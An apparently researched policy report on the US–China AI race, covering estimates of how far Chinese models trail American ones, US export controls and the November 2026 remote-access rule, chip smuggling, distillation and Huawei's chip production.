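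Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reply that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They would instead use economic pressure to get a mutual deal. Their objection seems strong against limits on the speed of AI development, because a country that is behind would give up its chance to catch up. It matters less for the narrow agreements, because China has its own reasons to keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands and would benefit even if its AI were less capable than that of the United States.

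A lead could also be useful in bargaining if the leader were willing to give some of it up. China might accept inspections or a limit on how fast it develops AI in return for more chips or better models. But Amodei's November essay insists on "holding the line on export controls" while pursuing cooperation, so he is asking Beijing to accept limits and stay behind. He may believe that a weaker China would have no better option. A frightened or resentful China might prefer to take more risks, though, as competitors do in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when enmity is high.

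Amodei's choice of words may also hinder cooperation with China. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He thinks such language also makes cooperation harder to defend politically in democracies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already denounced the September essay as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

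People who want the US to keep its lead can also want it to prepare for a deal with China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends policies to preserve US leadership. But it also wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to work out guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify that they are followed. These preparations wouldn't remove China's objection to being second, but they would help the two governments reach an agreement faster if both came to want one.

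### The companies' own interest

The companies that warn most loudly about losing the lead would also profit from keeping it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It would also make it harder for competitors to overtake the leading company.

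Anthropic's proposals on China would help its business in other ways. Restrictions on distillation would protect its products from cheaper imitations, which is why Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem and not a threat to national security. Promoting American AI abroad would bring American companies more customers. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of wanting to restrict open-source AI broadly to entrench its position. But the 2028 paper recommends closing loopholes in chip controls, deterring distillation and promoting American exports, not a general restriction on open models.

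Some of Anthropic's decisions have cost it money. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, said Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse access to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions. Anthropic also kept Mythos off the general market for about two months. These choices are some evidence that the company believes what it says, though a reputation for caution also helps it sell to governments and banks.

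Companies in the industry also have different financial interests. Nvidia earns money by selling chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling them to China would preserve American leverage. Transformer describes technology companies using the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships or weaker regulation, depending on what each wants. A company's financial interest is therefore a reason to look for independent evidence about its claims, especially those that outsiders can't easily check, such as how dangerous its unreleased models are and how quickly China would overtake it. The argument that a closer race leaves less time for safety doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made it eight years before the company existed.

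## How far behind is China?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few put them much closer. The researchers tested different skills and calculated "months behind" in different ways.

### Counting the months

The usual method is to take the follower's score on a test, find when the leader first scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had scored at least as well. By then the leading model, Fable 5, had reached 60, but the calculation doesn't use that score.

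The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores for four models show how much estimates of China's lag depend on the details of the method.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
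| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of the American models to score at least that, five months earlier, but it scored higher than K2.6, so this comparison understates the gap. The gap is 8.4 months if counted from GPT-5, which K2.6 narrowly beat. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 151.60 in late September 2025, which makes the gap just under seven months.

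The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence range for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, which is wider than the 6.1-point gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

All these calculations measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level matters more to someone deciding whether to equalise, but estimating it requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure, on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. For the second, scaling01 forecast that the Chinese trend would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after that model's launch in April.

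### What researchers measured in 2026

Epoch's May estimate is an average for the best open-weight models since January. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one model at a time. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance in hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses similar tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports a September estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for hacking only, so it doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 was behind the newest American models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, in general ability.

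| Month | Source | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index | 4 |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1–3 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4–6 |
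| September | Mozilla, in Ahmed | Open-weight models | 3–6 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then rescales ability so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. An eight-month gap can make a large practical difference. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

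The British institute used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

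Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and many people concluded that China had caught up. In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Marcus called it largely on a par with the best American models. Even before K3, Stanford's AI Index had found that the performance gap between the two countries had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

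A week after the K3 announcement, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was much less favorable to K3. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

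### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates cover open-weight models and others cover Chinese models, including closed ones such as some of Alibaba's. In the spring of 2026 this difference hardly mattered, because the open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. The period an estimate covers probably matters more. Epoch AI also estimates that all Chinese models since 2023 were seven months behind on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

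The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some of them weren't public. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train their models for public tests, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people running them may rent open models from hosting companies that run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers.

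An index's method can also change. In June, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 nine points above GLM-5.2. By late November, according to Ahmed, the two countries' best models scored 65 and 47, a gap of 18 points. But Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between, so these figures don't show that the gap doubled. Scaling01 also complains that tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the index, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

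Even on Epoch's index, the gap in points suggests a longer lag than the gap in months. Open-weight models trail by four months and eight points, but Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months. Part of the difference may come from counting back to the first American model that was at least as good, which made K2.6 look closer than it was.

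Distillation may make Chinese models look closer on some tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason K3 is weak at hacking. That is plausible, because American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers has less to copy. But Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. K3 was also weak at difficult mathematics, which it could have learned from American models. In Epoch's early results, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

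Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, three and a half months before the public could use Fable 5. A Chinese laboratory that matched Mythos would be that much further behind if its lag were counted from Anthropic's internal use rather than from the public release. A fair comparison would use internal dates for both sides. Scaling01 suspected in July that the leading American companies were holding back much stronger models for legal reasons, which would mean that K3's apparent success was partly due to timing.

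Estimates of the gap also omit price. On tasks that both models solved every time, the British institute paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. A fixed budget would therefore cover about 45 times as much of this work with the Chinese model. But a low price doesn't help with tasks the cheaper model can't do, and advertised prices may not reflect how much compute each model needs.

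### Is the gap widening?

Until the autumn, the evidence on whether the gap was narrowing was mixed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by three months, and in May 2026 that they lagged by four. On hacking, the British institute found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it isn't good evidence that the gap had grown again. Scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

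According to Ahmed's November headline, Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". This projects the possible effect of US chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation. Nobody has yet measured a general gap of that size since the new rule took effect. In early December, Hindustan Times still said Chinese developers had been around six months behind for some time, but expected that to change soon.

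There are good reasons to expect a wider gap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5 and might not release it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all the computing power it rents abroad, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. These details come from anonymous sources, though, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe.

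Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new Chinese model were no further behind at release than the last. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is five months behind on the day of its release, and American progress is steady. The lag then grows by a month for every month without a new model. With a release every six months, the lag reaches 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. With a release every year, it reaches 17 months and averages 11. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other companies would release models in between, as Z.ai did in November with the smaller GLM-5.4.

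The delays have already cast doubt on earlier forecasts. Scaling01's trend line projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range ending in late February 2027. A release in mid-2027 would fall outside that range.

### Would a six-month lead be enough to dominate?

A lead of about six months in released models doesn't look like dominance at today's rate of progress. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A country with such a model can do real damage and also look for flaws in its own software. But K3's failures on the Chrome flaws show that a model can be close behind on average and still lack an important ability. A six-month lead would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

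Benchmarks can't show whether a lead is decisive. The simulated company network had no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run.

The size of the gap determines which models the United States would have to share to make China's AI more equal to its own. If China is six months behind, a six-month-old American model would give it roughly what it already has. To make much difference, the United States would have to share its current models, and probably unreleased ones. Sharing would also help China most in the fields where it is furthest behind, including hacking, where the United States has especially strong reasons not to share.

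## Which US restrictions hold Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers are only about six months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Much of the computing power they have is American. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that of the 22 notable models built entirely in China up to 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. US controls have made good chips scarce in China since October 2022, but until November 2026 they left enough gaps for China's leading laboratories to keep using Nvidia's best hardware.

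### How did American chips keep reaching Chinese developers?

The early rules themselves had gaps. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 limits by designing the H800, which stayed just within them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that this chip was as effective as the restricted ones, and that Washington took a year to fix the oversight, updating the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek had also reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before the controls tightened.

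Chips last for years, so a ban on new sales takes time to have much effect. Heim made this point in early 2025, when some people were citing DeepSeek's success as proof that US export controls had failed. Training a leading model then took around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still get. He expected the controls to matter more if later models needed millions of chips.

Washington also allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in August 2025 if 15% of the revenue went to the US Treasury. In December, it approved the much better H200 for a 25% share. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, turned the new policy into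 a rule in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but would now judge each application separately. Exporters had to show that American buyers would not lose out, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States.

Smugglers supplied many of the chips that the US government would not license. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch's central estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

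Individual court cases cover only a small part of this smuggling. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s using falsified shipping records. If each chip cost $25,000, that would be 6,400 chips, and about a hundred such schemes would be needed to reach Epoch's central estimate.

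Trade statistics provide broader but less direct evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. A report by the nonprofit C4ADS, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, describes some of the methods. Chinese universities buy restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts, traders send them through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and shell companies hide the real buyer.

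Renting computing capacity was easier because it seemed to be legal. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. Officials may have left this open because renting, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests, let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and preserved leverage for later. Much of the rented capacity was in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

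### How much of China's compute comes this way?

The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting capacity abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. The other sources it counted were chips made in China and legal imports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, of which about 1 million were rented.

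The smuggling share is the hardest to check. In an earlier calculation, the institute assumed that smugglers would bring China 4% of the chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000 chips. Other researchers have quite different figures.

| Estimate | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 million (implied) | Not given | About a third |
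| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | More than a third | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Not given | About a fifth | Not given |

The April figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the November ones from its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The estimate of the rented share fell so much partly because ChinaTalk had built a new model of Chinese compute, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less.

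If the institute is right, about 45% of China's compute, or 2.1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents, comes from the two channels that Washington is now trying to close. Renting was also becoming more important. Before the November rule, the institute expected it to account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China would add by the end of 2027.

These averages probably understate how much the leading laboratories depend on rented chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working closely together, and the clusters available abroad are much larger than most built with Chinese chips. ChinaTalk estimates that about a third of the compute suitable for frontier training is rented.

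### What did the November rule change?

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that parts of the government had disagreed about whether to act.

The rule mostly works through chip suppliers, which need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's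 newer B200s. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without its chip supplier needing a licence, but not 800.

Splitting the work between data centres doesn't avoid the rule if they are digitally linked and share the work. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese one. Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to tell them, BIS presumes that the suppliers know about a prohibited use unless they resolve the doubt before shipping.

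Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS will decide case by case and hasn't said what it will consider.

BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal, because a 2023 rule covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the capacity. In May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells, it had similarly said that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences for purchases since November 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past renting contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate such access. A court challenge could therefore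 matter as much as any loophole.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that someone there will divert them. Sales to buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report each one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

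The other change affects foundries, the factories that make chips for companies that only design them. A Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it without a licence, provided that the foundry or the packaging company certified that the chip fell outside the controls. The rule removes most of these ways for Chinese designers to avoid a licence. According to the Financial Times, as reported by ChinaTalk, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have paused shipments of chips to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually. The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

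### Where could the rule leak?

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent the same chips there. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which video to show next. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-form video platform, probably ByteDance. BIS will have to determine whether chips supposedly used to rank videos are actually being used to train a language model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that a broad reading of the exemption would create a huge loophole.

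ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would set back China's supply of frontier compute in late 2028 by a little more than a month. Stopping half would set it back by five or six months. The delay to Chinese models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can copy what American ones have already worked out.

Enforcement is the biggest uncertainty. The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule that other departments wrote, after what Rhodium Group describes as months of stalling over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and it is under US criminal investigation over possible diversion of chips to China. It denies wrongdoing.

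On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed, three of its affiliates and three other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS will refuse their licence applications by default. One of the seven, Apex, belongs to Alibaba and obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. McGuire thinks the listing lacks the usual wording to cover chips made abroad with American technology. BIS rejects his reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

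Congress may go further. Gulf News expects members of both parties to attach export control bills to the annual defence legislation. Nvidia has also begun tracking where its chips are, which could make smuggling harder whatever the Commerce Department does.

### Can China still buy the H200?

The January policy, which lets BIS license H200 sales to China case by case, is formally still in place, but few chips seem to be shipping. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without a decision. These chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies have abroad.

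*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, refers to a halt in Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. It also quotes White House adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Beijing has largely blocked H200 imports, although companies reportedly have many of the chips stored in Hong Kong. Rhodium Group includes the withdrawal of H200 licences in its strict scenario, so this would add to the current restrictions.

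### Limits on copying American models

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Some, such as Anthropic, refuse Chinese customers, but distillers can open accounts under false names, so developers also look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts sending similar prompts, and close those accounts. They can also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a student model less to learn from. The China researcher Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that American laboratories share information about these attempts with one another.

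Distillation is valuable to a developer with few chips because it saves compute. A laboratory that teaches a model to reason without distillation has to run many experiments that fail. A better model's answers show what the result should look like, so the laboratory can skip some of those experiments. Restricting both chips and distillation therefore does more damage than restricting only one, because a laboratory can't use either to make up for losing the other. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen calls the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term.

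The Institute for Progress estimates that America's advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled its models, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. On this estimate, ending distillation completely would roughly double the present gap, bringing it within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by closing the loopholes in chip controls as well.

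The 13-month figure depends on how much progress a given amount of compute produces, which nobody knows precisely. Distillation is also hard to separate from other reasons a follower catches up, such as reading published research or using chips more efficiently. Chan doesn't think distillation fully explains Chinese progress. Blocking it may also give laboratories more reason to steal a model's weights, which would be worse than learning from its answers.

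### The first effects

Some companies have said publicly that they expect delays, but many of the other reports come from unnamed sources.

| Company | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Slower training and later updates for its Hunyuan models | Statement by its president, Martin Lau |
| Alibaba | Compute shortage could worsen for two years; more training of its Qwen models on its own chips | Statement by its chief executive, Eddie Wu |
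| DeepSeek | Limits on the length of documents its chatbot reads, to free compute for training | Limits visible to users; reason from unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek | Training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Z.ai | Expected to suffer more than the large companies | Press forecast |
| ByteDance | Bankers reconsidering finance for Nvidia chips that a Singapore company would rent to it | Press report, unnamed source |

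The November rule didn't cause all of this, because the shortage began earlier and existing providers could still serve Chinese customers when these reports appeared. A Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times reports that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July and apologised in October for limiting use of its models. Oracle had also cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. But lenders and suppliers can act before a deadline, so the rule may already have made some of these problems worse.

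The forecasts are bleaker for small laboratories than for large companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and their other businesses can pay for more. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar describes stalling as "an existential risk" for such companies. Companies that only use AI in their products have noticed little effect, since few of them train their own models.

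### Do the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling them. They probably would not have gone to that trouble if Chinese chips had been as good.

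Some people in China agree with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the controls also speed up self-reliance. Chen says the November restrictions made everyone "more determined" to switch to domestic chips. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, thinks the shift will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test of whether Huawei's chips can train a frontier model.

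Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing decided on self-reliance long ago. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, thinks Chinese leaders mean to steal what they need, develop it themselves or do both, according to Hindustan Times. Seven months before the rule, Chan described China as "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". Selling more chips is therefore unlikely to persuade the government to give up that goal.

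But Chinese companies haven't always done what their government wanted. They kept training on Nvidia's chips for as long as they could, which left Huawei without its most demanding customers. The rule probably changes their behaviour. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks it could speed up China's timetable by making companies take domestic chips more seriously, though she expects progress to "take a while".

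Market shares are a poor way to judge whether the controls have backfired. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But their share can rise even if they make no more chips. Suppose China installs 100 chips a year, of which 40 are Chinese. If it loses the 60 foreign chips and Chinese output stays the same, the Chinese share rises to 100% while the total falls by 60%. Only growth in Chinese output beyond what would have happened without the controls would show that they had backfired.

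Extra orders can increase that output only if Chinese factories can make more chips. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to be a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips. Chinese factories also struggle to get advanced chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies restrict. If these shortages last, Huawei will have more customers than it can supply, and Chinese developers will be short of compute for years. If China overcomes them, its chipmakers will have a large and committed market because Chinese developers lost access to American chips.

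By changing its policy, Washington may have ended up with some of the disadvantages of both allowing and blocking chip sales. Approving chips one year and blocking them the next lets China build up a stockpile and gives Chinese companies a reason not to rely on American suppliers. Now that Washington has moved to cut off chip rentals as well, a later offer to restore access would be worth less to a Chinese company that had already rewritten its software for Huawei's chips.

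## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

Chinese companies make many AI chips, but far too few to replace American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate for Huawei, equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or at most about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

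An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory called a foundry prints on silicon. Another company makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. Developers then need software to use the chip. Chinese companies can do all of this, but are much weaker at some steps than others.

### Designing for the factories China has

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. At the 8-bit arithmetic often used in training, it is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, which is more common for running finished models. Epoch assumes that the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar.

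Huawei has to design its chips around what Chinese factories can make. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, had two large pieces of silicon, called dies, each about 665 square millimetres. Many of these dies reportedly came from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry, from which Huawei had bought wafers through a shell company. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and Huawei shrank its dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably so that a larger share of them would work.

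Huawei plans to roughly double performance with each generation, and has moved the first Ascend 960 up to early 2027. But Nvidia is improving too. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, is specified to have about 40% of the 8-bit performance of the chip Nvidia planned to release in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

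Huawei has Chinese competitors, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate over whether to build versatile chips like Nvidia's or custom ones that do fewer things more efficiently. More designers may produce better chips, but they don't add factory capacity. Cambricon and Alibaba also compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

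### How many chips work?

The best foundries print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and allows more errors. Its leading process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser.

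The yield is the share of dies that work. Flaws are scattered across every wafer, the disc of silicon from which a foundry cuts its dies, and one flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die. If there are *D* fatal flaws per square centimetre and a die covers *A* square centimetres, the yield is roughly e^(−*DA*). In an example from Epoch, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 fatal flaws per square centimetre. The table applies the same rate to other die sizes, ignoring the waste at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer.

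| Die size (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Dies per chip | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 516 | 70% | 361 | 1 | 361 |
| 400 | 177 | 35% | 62 | 2 | 31 |
| 665 | 106 | 18% | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| 800 | 88 | 12% | 11 | 1 | 11 |

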